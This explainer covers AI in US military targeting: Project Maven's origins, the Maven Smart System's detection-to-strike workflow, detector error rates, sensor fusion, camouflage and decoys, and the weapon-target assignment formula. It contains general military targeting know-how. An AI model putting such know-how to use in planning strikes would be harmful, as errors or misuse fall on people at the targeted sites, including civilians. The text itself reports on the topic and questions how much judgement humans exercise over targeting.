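# AI in Military Command and Control: Project Maven, Battle Networks and Human Oversight of Targeting

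## Military targeting and how Project Maven began

Artificial intelligence in military command and control is software that helps armed forces turn sensor data into decisions about where to send forces and what to strike. It marks objects in drone and satellite imagery, combines reports from many sources on one map, proposes targets and weapons, and passes orders between headquarters and units. The best documented example is the Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by the American company Palantir for the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The platform grew out of Project Maven, which the department began in 2017. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International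 Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Supporters and critics disagree about how often such software errs and how much people still decide when they approve what it has prepared.

### Command, intelligence and targets

Command and control, or C2, is the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. A typical example is the air operations centre, a command post where an air commander's staff plan missions, allocate aircraft, follow the fighting and assess the results. Every day they issue a schedule of missions called the air tasking order. Each order takes days to prepare, so staff at the centre described in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* work on about five at once. Analysts assess the results of the oldest while strategists set objectives for the newest.

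The staff work from intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data, which includes drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted communications, reports from informants, and public material such as social media posts. Raw footage is of little use to a commander until someone has watched it, recognised what it shows and sent a report to the people who need it. US forces call this work processing, exploitation and dissemination, and Project Maven started as an attempt to speed up only this work.

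*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual that binds all the US services, defines targeting as choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. A target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something intangible such as a computer network, and the response can be a bomb, jamming or a cyber operation. A target's importance depends on what the enemy can do with it and on whether the commander's objectives require stopping that, so belonging to the enemy does not by itself make something a target.

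American doctrine divides targeting into two categories according to the time available. Deliberate targeting covers targets that the staff know about early enough to include in a plan or an air tasking order. It follows a six-phase cycle. The commander sets objectives and guidance; the staff develop and rank candidate targets; they work out which weapons or other means would have the desired effect; the commander approves a list and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the missions; and analysts assess the outcome. During development, each target must pass two checks. In target vetting, intelligence agencies verify that the information and analysis behind the proposal are accurate. In target validation, the staff check whether the target still matters to the objectives and whether an attack would comply with the law of war. The staff also keep a restricted list of places that forces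 may attack only under special conditions, and a no-strike list of hospitals, churches and other protected sites.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets identified too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force says it is a mistake to equate deliberate targets with fixed ones and dynamic targets with moving ones. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a warehouse becomes a dynamic target if analysts learn what is inside it too late to include it in the plan. The work is essentially the same for both categories, but a dynamic target may leave only minutes to do it.

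### One vehicle through the targeting chain

US forces handle dynamic targets in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The military calls this sequence the targeting chain or the kill chain. Suppose, for example, that an enemy hides rocket launchers on lorries, and that before dawn a drone films a lorry with a long covered load leaving a warehouse at the edge of a town.

*Find.* The commander has named launchers as a priority, so planners have sent sensors, including the drone, to the roads where they expect one to appear. An analyst watching the video notices the lorry and reports it as a possible target that deserves a closer look.

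In the *fix* step, the staff turn other sensors on the lorry, perhaps a second drone or a radar aircraft, to identify it and pinpoint its location. Somebody has to decide whether the lorry justifies taking those sensors off their planned work. Analysts combine the sources, conclude that the load is a launcher, and estimate how long it will stay within reach. Their identification has to satisfy the rules of engagement, the directives that set out when and how forces may fight.

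*Track.* Sensors follow the lorry continuously as it drives. If it enters a tunnel and two similar lorries come out, the analysts have lost the track. They must then repeat the fix, and possibly the find.

*Target.* This can be the longest step because it includes most of the checks. The staff decide what effect they want, since blocking the road might work as well as destroying the launcher. They check the no-strike and restricted lists, look for friendly troops nearby, estimate the harm to civilians and compare the aircraft and munitions within range. A lawyer reviews the proposal, and an officer with the required authority approves it. If the lorry parks beside a clinic, the estimate may rule out a large bomb, or the staff may wait until the lorry drives on.

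In the *engage* step, the staff confirm once more that the lorry is hostile and send the order to the crew, who must receive and understand it. The operations centre monitors the attack.

In the *assess* step, staff use sensors to check whether the launcher is out of action, then decide whether to recommend a second strike. They may also discover that the target was misidentified, if they check for that.

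In practice the steps overlap. The crew of an armed drone can find and fix a target almost simultaneously with the same camera, and a well-drilled staff will start choosing weapons while others are still confirming the identification. Analysts can work backwards, using recorded video to trace a vehicle to the camp it came from. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that speed has drawbacks. With less time, the staff give less thought to details such as fuse settings and the direction of attack, and they may divert an aircraft that carries the wrong munition, which raises the risk of failure or of harm to bystanders.

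Different people carry out these steps. Intelligence analysts identify and locate objects. Targeting officers, or "targeteers" in Air Force usage, connect each object to the commander's objectives, match weapons to it and estimate the damage a strike would cause around it. Lawyers, called judge advocates in the US forces, examine the proposal against the law of war and the rules of engagement. They give advice, but "military commanders and operators make the ultimate targeting decisions", in the Air Force's words.

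The commander who approves a strike can be a general with days to consider it or a duty officer with minutes. For a planned mission, the joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, approves the list of targets, and the authority to attack then normally passes to the crew. For a dynamic target, the joint force commander can delegate the decision to the air commander, who can pass it to the chief of combat operations in the air operations centre. For some politically sensitive targets, the decision stays with someone above the joint force commander.

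These are the procedures US forces set for themselves, and they are not evidence of what staff do when they are busy. The US Air Force warns that staff absorbed in the daily routine can fall into "blind target servicing", striking whatever target comes next without asking what purpose the strike serves.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Militaries can use AI at any of the six steps in the chain, and the kind of system it is depends on what it does there. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and they distinguish systems that advise people from weapons that act without them.

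A decision support system informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Such systems have existed since the 1970s, at first as elaborate decision trees that experts wrote by hand. More recent ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. The Israeli military uses a decision support system called Gospel, which processes drone footage, intercepted communications and data on people's movements, and proposes buildings, tunnels, bridges and other structures as targets. Israel maintains that a person must approve every attack.

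An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human input at the time. These weapons are not new. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that attacks radars, is one example. People decide where and when to launch it and what sort of signal it should seek, but nobody chooses the particular radar it hits.

Drones with last-mile autonomy lie on the border between human-controlled and autonomous weapons. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module meant to keep a drone on target when Russian jamming cuts the link to its operator. If the operator had already chosen a vehicle when the link failed, the software is carrying out a human decision. If the link failed earlier and the software may choose among several vehicles, the drone is working as an autonomous weapon. Wood and colleagues conclude that many such drones are not properly autonomous weapons, although they can act as one when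 the need arises.

With last-mile weapons, Wood and colleagues worry mainly about reliability, meaning whether the weapon will hit what its users meant it to hit. With software that recommends targets, they also worry that its users may leave the weighing of a life-and-death decision to the software while keeping the formal right to make it.

The Maven Smart System is decision support. A user selects an object that the software has detected, compares the aircraft or other weapons available, and orders the strike. That label describes who formally decides, but not how much judgement that person exercises. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the programme by the journalist Katrina Manson. An officer she interviewed described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who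 commanded the first Army corps to use the platform for targeting, told Manson that Maven was a weapons system and that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". By the usual definition, Maven is not currently a weapons system, because a person still approves each strike. But a person who accepts everything adds little to the decision, and Kraus argues that such software narrows the gap between assisted and fully automated targeting.

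### More video than analysts could watch

Project Maven began with a much narrower aim. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces had more cameras in the air than trained analysts, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. There are no precise public figures for the military backlog, but CSIS cites a commercial comparison. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images.

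Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel who had long worked with bad tools, had the idea of giving the job to software. A few months after the attacks of September 2001, he was in Afghanistan, listing al-Qaeda targets in Excel and drawing their connections in PowerPoint. In 2011, before Maven began, he helped bring Palantir's data platform to US forces there, and it gained 250 users in eight weeks. By combining scattered records, the platform showed that US troops had raided one location at least 20 times.

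Some years later, at the Pentagon, Cukor proposed using AI on drone video. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, liked the idea and wanted a demonstration. One of Cukor's colleagues went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. According to Kraus, the resulting program put a white dot on the screen whenever a specific object appeared, which was enough to convince Work.

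On 26 April 2017, Work signed the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its stated aim was to turn the department's enormous volume of data into usable intelligence "at speed". The team's first task was to automate, or at least assist, the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State, using computer vision, meaning software that recognises objects in images. Work told the team to organise the labelling of data from which the algorithms would learn, to obtain algorithms and computing power, and to build the results into existing military systems in bursts of 90 days. The under secretary for intelligence would oversee the team, which would report to Work every month. The team had six members at the start, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

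Cukor, who ran the project, told a technology conference later that year that the algorithms would look for 38 classes of object. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* also records Cukor saying that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". At this stage, the project covered the find step of the targeting chain and part of the fix step, but nothing from weapon choice onwards. The team met its deadline and fielded algorithms before the end of 2017. Intelligence users praised them in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but Manson later learned that special operators in Somalia had found the software useless and disconnected it.

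### Google's exit and Palantir's platform

The department had said from the start that it could not build such software alone. In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI tools for analysing drone footage, while its cloud business was courting government customers. Many employees objected when they learned of the work. In April 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, stating that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud division, told staff that the contract would expire in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" (Fortune, 2018, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*).

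The protest changed Google's policy more than it changed Maven. The company published a set of AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, but withdrew the promise less than seven years later. Its algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended. The Maven team kept using them afterwards, with another firm maintaining them until Apple bought that firm in early 2020. By 2026 Google had agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Fortune (2026) reported that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and that the company's leadership stood by it.

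Google and Palantir did different work on Maven, although CSIS describes Palantir as stepping in shortly after Google withdrew. Google supplied algorithms that recognised objects, and at first military users saw the results inside whatever program they already used for watching drone video. In 2018, while Google's contract was still running, Cukor asked several organisations, including Palantir and the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, to develop a dedicated platform that would show video, other data and the algorithms' detections together. Palantir's prototype largely won out and became the Maven Smart System. The work also rescued Palantir's business with the Pentagon, which had seemed to be winding down.

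People often use "Maven" to mean either Project Maven or the Maven Smart System. Project Maven is the programme, and its products include computer-vision models that recognise targets in imagery. The Maven Smart System, another of its products, is the software platform where users see those models' detections alongside many other feeds and act on them. An error by a vision model is therefore a different failure from a flaw in the platform's display, and different contractors or offices may be responsible for each.

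The platform extended Maven beyond video analysis. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing how it could help with targeting, and the programme started to train models on satellite images, which do not depend on aircraft that an enemy can shoot down or jam. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used the system to prepare "points of interest" for Ukrainian forces. Each gave the approximate position of a possible target, its elevation and the time of the observation. The term was meant to avoid suggesting that the United States was itself fighting Russia. On some days the corps passed on 70 points of interest, and on the busiest day 267, according to Kraus. Five years after Cukor's assurance, people still selected the targets, but Maven was helping to supply them in large numbers.

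### Divided management and a growing contract

In 2022 the department split up the programme's management. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps for the US government, took the geospatial work, including the production of computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office, a newer body inside the Pentagon, paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text-based functions, and the under secretary for intelligence kept certain duties. *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported that in October a senior official blamed the slow handover on Congress, which had not passed a full budget and so had left the move without funding.

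Two years later, in May 2024, the Army awarded Palantir a separate $480 million contract for the platform. The contract notice, reprinted in AFCEA's *Army Contracts Artificial Intelligence Targeting System*, still described it as a prototype. The Army had received one bid. The work was to run until May 2029 and begin with five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function such as transport. In May 2025 the department added $795 million, raising the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

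A ceiling limits what the department may order under a contract, so neither figure shows what it has spent. In DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025), an Army official said that the department raised the ceiling in anticipation of future demand and that "no acquisition decisions have been made". The programme's full budget is secret, and for years the department has exempted Maven from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. Much of the public history therefore relies on interviews such as Manson's, and Kraus notes that military insiders may at times have given Manson a curated view.

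Demand was rising. In the week of the increase, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said Maven had more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as in January. NATO had recently bought its own version of the platform. The Pentagon was still funding the Maven Smart System without a permanent line in the defence budget. It moved to create one only in March 2026, during the war with Iran.

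## Finding objects in sensor data

By September 2026 the Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The yellow boxes on their screens are detections. A detection is a computer-vision model's output that an object of a given class, such as a tank, is at a given place, with a score for how well the image fits that class. Some detections are wrong. How many depends on the quality of the model, how rare the object is, and whether the place resembles the one where the training images were taken.

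### From an image to a labelled box

A computer-vision model learns from images in which people have drawn a box around each object of interest and attached a class label such as "tank" or "lorry". During training, the model processes an image and outputs its own boxes and labels. A program measures how far these are from the human ones and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the model can mark objects in images it was not trained on. Developers hold back some labelled images for testing, because a model can do well on its training images and badly on new ones.

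Training an algorithm to find objects takes a lot of data. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, says a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. But large totals can mislead. The maker of a South Korean anti-tank missile advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 video frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate is less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed. They accept that the developers probably chose the frames with care, but doubt that the data is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles with people inside.

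Developers also need images of things that are not targets. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, writes that these negative examples often matter as much as positive ones. Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's computer-vision models. A model trained on many images of rocket launchers but none of lorries loaded with pipes may learn to label any long load on a lorry as a launcher.

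Military objects are also small and often hidden. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, compared finding them with checking travellers' faces at airports. He explained that a face fills about 80% of the airport camera's view, while an object in a satellite image may fill about 0.02%. In an image of ten million pixels, that would be 2,000 pixels, or a square about 45 pixels wide.

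For each object it finds, a trained model outputs a class label, the corners of a box around it and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The detections that NGA bought from the satellite company Maxar (2025) covered types of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars. A model may produce thousands of low-scoring candidates in one image, so its users or developers set a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the software displays a box that scores 0.7 and discards one that scores 0.5.

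A score of 0.9 means that the model is right nine times out of ten only if someone has compared its scores with the truth, on images like the ones it now processes, and corrected the difference. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental targeting model that rated its confidence at 90% but was right about 25% of the time in real conditions. The general blamed the training data, according to Air Force Times. Pierson notes that American forces and intelligence agencies have little doctrine on how staff should treat such scores.

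Drone video is a series of still images, and the model produces a new set of boxes for each one. Tracking software links the boxes that appear to show the same object. It uses an object's speed and direction to predict where the object should be in the next frame, then gives the same identity number to the nearest box of similar size and appearance. Staff can then follow one vehicle instead of thousands of separate boxes, and many single-frame errors disappear, but persistent errors remain. A model that mistakes a load of pipes for a launcher will probably do so in every frame, so a hundred matching frames are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent observations. The software can also swap the identities of two similar vehicles that pass close to each other.

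Software must then convert the box into a point on a map. It calculates the coordinates from the camera's position and angle and the height of the ground, and an error in any of these moves the point. "You can detect all you want," Whitworth said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, but a detection without a precise location is a problem.

### How many of the flags are right

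Recall is the share of the objects being sought that a model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of other objects that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. An officer looking at a yellow box needs to know the precision, but cannot work it out from recall and the false-positive rate alone, because precision also depends on how common the object is.

Suppose a model with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers. It flags 90 launchers and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which is 495. Only 90 of its 585 flags are right, so its precision is about 15%.

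A single accuracy figure is close to useless for rare objects. The model sorted 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully call it 95% accurate. But a model that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, because 9,900 of the vehicles are not launchers.

The same model's flags would be right far more often at a missile base, where launchers are more common. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles there were launchers, the model would flag 450 of them and 25 other vehicles, so 95% of its flags would be right. A commander who learned to trust the model at the base would be badly misled by its flags on a public road.

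Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table below uses invented but plausible rates for the 10,000 vehicles in the first example.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 15% | 98 | 2 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
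| High | 70% | 1% | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |
| Very high | 40% | 0.1% | 40 | 60 | 10 | 80% |

The best row depends on how the flags will be used. Staff who fear that a launcher is about to fire at their own troops may prefer the low threshold, provided they have enough analysts to check nearly 1,600 flags. When analysts and time are short, a high threshold produces a list short enough to review, but it omits 30 launchers, and reviewers cannot tell from the screen that they exist. Reviewers can remove false alarms at any setting, although how reliably they do so is a separate question.

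### Merging sources on one map

Checking a detection against a different kind of evidence can also raise precision. The Maven Smart System brings many kinds together. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. Many of the sensors use their own data formats, and before the platform existed analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Cukor recalled that staff spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. The Pentagon's AI chief said in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

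To merge reports, which the military calls fusion, software first converts them to the same coordinates and clock. It then must work out which reports concern the same object. A radar return and a video box 20 metres apart may be one lorry or two, depending on how precise each sensor is and how far a lorry could have driven between the two observations. If the reports match, the software joins them in one record with a position, a time, a type and links to the sources. The map shows the record as a symbol. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg investigation, describes yellow outlines around possible targets and blue ones around friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones.

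One benefit is coverage, since radar works through cloud and infrared cameras work at night. The other is corroboration. In the launcher example, the model flagged 585 vehicles at the medium threshold. If a second sensor with the same 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate checks each of them, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it will confirm 81 of the 90 launchers and about 25 of the 495 other vehicles. Precision rises from 15% to 76%, but the two sensors together miss nine more launchers than the first alone. Whitworth, who had worked in targeting for almost 36 years, likewise argued in The Cipher Brief that a positive identification should rest on several overlapping sources.

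The calculation fails if the two sensors make the same mistakes. A dummy launcher that fools one drone's camera will probably fool another's. Two intelligence reports may come from the same informant. Central Command's 179 sources are therefore not all independent, and a map symbol based on five reports may rest on a single observation that analysts have copied four times.

Outdated records are a particular danger. In 1999 US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which had recently moved. According to the American account, one map showed the change but others did not. Somebody had doubts and tried to telephone, but could not reach the right person in time. Manson, interviewed in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), says a connected system could make it much easier to notice conflicting records and warn everyone at once. But it could also pass a wrong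 target from the database to strike planners faster than before, with fewer chances for anyone to object. An outdated record also appears to have led to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

A mistake spreads in a merged system because other records come to depend on it. Suppose an analyst labels a building as a headquarters and the label appears on every user's map. A later report on a car that stopped there may then say it visited a headquarters, which looks like new evidence for the original label. New images may not help, since drone video can show that the building is still standing but not who works in it. A system can limit the damage if each record keeps its source and date and any correction reaches everything derived from that record. Defenders of Maven told Manson that its data are better tagged than military data ever were and that headquarters can audit them. That makes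 an old record easier to trace, but a person still has to check it.

### Unfamiliar terrain, weather and deception

A model's error rates hold only for images similar to those its developers tested it on. According to *Point, click, destroy*, some Maven models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of dense green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. People look similar from above in both places, but the models had probably learned in training to detect them partly by their contrast with pale ground.

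The same problem arose in Ukraine in 2022. Models trained mostly on deserts failed to recognise tanks in snow and struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that the 18th Airborne Corps gathered new satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had contractors including Microsoft and Amazon retrain the models overnight. The models became much better at finding tanks. Such a failure can be fixed quickly if someone notices it, hundreds of enemy vehicles are exposed on an open road, and engineers can get images of them.

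Pierson reports that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the images they need to retrain a model, and that approval procedures freeze the model at the version officials tested while the enemy keeps changing its equipment. The 18th Airborne Corps avoided some of these problems by developing and testing with companies in 90-day cycles. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that soldiers in one exercise noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

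An enemy who knows about the software will also try to defeat it. Camouflage lowers recall because nets, branches or a change of outline push a real launcher's score below the threshold, so no box appears. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front "because they are all still camouflaged". He considers it effective in large offensives against targets in the open.

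CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives a more optimistic account. It reports that recognition software on drones works at an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and counters camouflage and decoys that can deceive the human eye. It also reports that the models need constant new battlefield data as the enemy's methods improve. Both accounts can be true, since success depends on how recently the developers retrained the model and how well the enemy has hidden its vehicles. Matviyuk's figure reflects one manufacturer's experience, and neither account is a controlled test.

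Decoys mainly reduce precision. Suppose that 200 of the 9,900 other vehicles in the example are dummy launchers, and that the model flags 90% of them, as it does real launchers. It then flags 180 decoys along with 90 launchers and 485 ordinary vehicles, and its precision falls from 15% to 12%. The loss is larger when staff raise the threshold. At the high setting in the table, decoys cut precision from 41% to 23%, because a good dummy scores as highly as a real launcher and stays on the list. Staff can probably rule it out only with another kind of evidence, such as whether there is heat from an engine or radio traffic from a crew.

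### Published accuracy figures

Public figures on Maven's accuracy are few, old and hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after the first combat trials began. Yet Kraus says that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. These figures may describe different models in different places, but both could be true of the same model. Kraus's figure concerns precision, the share of detections that are correct, while "accuracy" can mean several things. The launcher model, for example, was 95% accurate with a precision of 15%.

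The most quoted figures on Maven's accuracy are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These rates do not show how many other objects the software flagged by mistake, so nobody can use them to calculate how likely a flagged object is to be correctly identified.

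These figures are historical, and vision models have advanced a good deal since 2024. Pierson notes that newer general-purpose models need fewer specially labelled images to work with a new sensor or landscape. Maven's current models are therefore probably better, but NGA does not appear to have published a newer figure.

Since then, officials have mostly announced figures on speed and volume. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that latency, the delay before the models deliver detections, had improved by 80% in a year. In Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, he said that analysts had sorted through 40% more imagery in the past year with the software's help. Both figures could be true even if the models' errors had increased. NGA has also written formal criteria for evaluating models and accredited two of them, one in Maven, according to MeriTalk's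 *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation suggests that the agency measures accuracy internally, but outsiders cannot learn the results from it.

Comparing people and software on the same images also ignores scale, which is the reason for buying the software. According to the Modern War Institute (2026), algorithms can identify objects at a larger scale than people can, though not necessarily more accurately. Manson told The Verge that before Maven, analysts sometimes examined as little as 4% of the drone video that US forces collected. If 100 launchers were spread evenly through all the footage, analysts who recognised 84% of what they watched but watched only 4% of the video would find about three. Software that recognised 60% and processed everything would find 60, along with an unknown number of false alarms.

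This is a strong argument for using software to search. Pierson goes further, proposing that machines do the first pass by default and that analysts have to justify scanning by hand. The argument is much weaker for relying on the software's labels when choosing what to strike. Before Project Maven began, AI experts advised the Pentagon to start with a problem where lives were not at stake and "occasional failures wouldn't be disastrous", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Sorting video fitted that description as long as a false alarm only wasted an analyst's time.

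### A recognised object and a lawful target

Even a detector that correctly identified every launcher by its shape in an image would leave most of the legal question open. Whether forces may attack a launcher depends on whose it is, what it is being used for, who is nearby and what harm the attack would cause. According to Probasco, in the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, soldiers practised finding, identifying and locating possible targets, and only then narrowed them down to the lawful and valid ones.

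Pierson writes that for general analysis it is often enough to know that an object is a tank, but targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. The two tanks, of Soviet and Russian design, look much alike. Even identifying the model correctly may not show which side a tank belongs to, since both Russia and Ukraine have used the T-72. People are harder still to identify. A vision model can detect a person carrying a long object, but whether that person is a fighter, a guard or a farmer depends on conduct and circumstances that may not be visible from the air.

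Sometimes people control the setting so that any object a model detects can be presumed to be a target. In 2020 American soldiers for the first time struck a target that an AI program had located and identified, according to a Bloomberg account reproduced in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The target was a tank on an Army training ground, where anything that looks like a target tank is one. Manson has heard a similar argument about a war with China at sea. If civilian ships have had time to leave a defined area, planners might accept a model that detects a vessel without recognising which one it is. The conclusion that the vessel is hostile would then come from the warning to shipping, not from the model, and it would be wrong for any fishing boat whose crew had not heard the warning or could not leave.

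In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American sensors were pointed at the compound. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the three men inside died. The third, Barakat, lost an arm, and later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

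The software correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed. The commander still had to judge during a raid whether its occupants were a threat, and that question remains in dispute. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

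## From a detected object to a strike order

In the Maven Smart System, users can act on a detection from the same screen that marks it with a yellow box. They can turn the box into a proposed target, choose a weapon, send the order and watch the strike.

### Five actions on one screen

The table gives the sequence shown in the Department of Defense's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them. The details of nomination come from Palantir's published material on Target Workbench, its tool for managing targets.

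| Step | What the user does | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Clicks a yellow box and confirms or corrects its label | The image or video, the label, and any other data the user has switched on |
| Nominate | Turns the detection into a proposed target and attaches intelligence | A card on a board, in the column for the current stage |
| Compare | Reviews the aircraft and other weapons that could strike | Candidate weapons with their time to strike, distance and fuel |
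| Order | Chooses one and sends the order | The target and the chosen option in the same interface |
| Watch | Follows the strike and judges the result | Video or other sensor data from the place |

A user can nominate a target with a few clicks. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describing the process in a video of the software as "left click, right click, left click". The card then sits on what Palantir compares to a Kanban board, a display that offices use to track jobs, with one column for each stage of the work. A unit can name the columns after its own targeting stages, and permissions determine who may act on a card or issue a warning about it. The same software could therefore hold a card until an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer have each approved it, or let one person move it through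 every stage. Later reviewers depend on what earlier users attached. In the earlier example of the lorry with the long covered load, the card may look complete even if nobody attached the report that the lorry has parked beside a clinic.

CSIS's account of the demonstrations goes from selecting a detection to comparing weapons without mentioning target vetting, legal review or an estimate of civilian harm. US doctrine requires all three, and a headquarters may do them on the board, in other software or in conversation. The demonstrations don't show whether staff skip these checks or how carefully they do them.

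At the comparison stage, the software starts to propose ways to strike. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley said that Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action. A course of action is an outline plan, which here covers details such as the direction of attack and the munitions. For the lorry, the list might contain an armed drone six minutes away and a jet 15 minutes away that would need to refuel. The officer chooses between them, but the software determines which aircraft are listed. Wood and colleagues add that the way a system presents its recommendations can incline people to accept them.

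A strike order may need only one human action. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reported after talking to Palantir representatives in May 2026 that a unit can automate enough of the platform that a person only approves the target and software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. The person who approves the target this way may never have compared the weapons that could be used. Rozouvan's account describes what the software can do, and US forces may have set it up differently in Iran.

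After the strike, the user watches the site through whatever sensors cover it. Video can show that the lorry is burning, but it may not show whether the lorry was carrying a launcher or pipes.

### How software can rank weapons

Maven's ranking algorithm is not public. CSIS says only that Maven can propose and rank candidate assets for a strike. Palantir says that its board accepts several tools for pairing weapons with targets, so there may be more than one algorithm. But the textbook version of the pairing problem shows what people must supply to any such program.

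Researchers call it the weapon-target assignment problem. Planners have several weapons and several targets, and each weapon has an estimated chance of destroying each target. They want the plan that leaves the least value standing. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) gives the standard formula, which with *i* for targets and *j* for weapons is:

$$\min \sum_i V_i \prod_j (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

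Here V_i is the value of target *i*, p_ij is the chance that weapon *j* destroys it, and x_ij is 1 if the plan sends weapon *j* to target *i* and 0 otherwise. The chance that the target survives that weapon is 1 − p_ij. Raising this to the power x_ij gives 1 for weapons sent elsewhere, so they don't affect the product. The product is the chance that the target survives every weapon sent against it. The formula multiplies that chance by the target's value and adds up the results for all targets.

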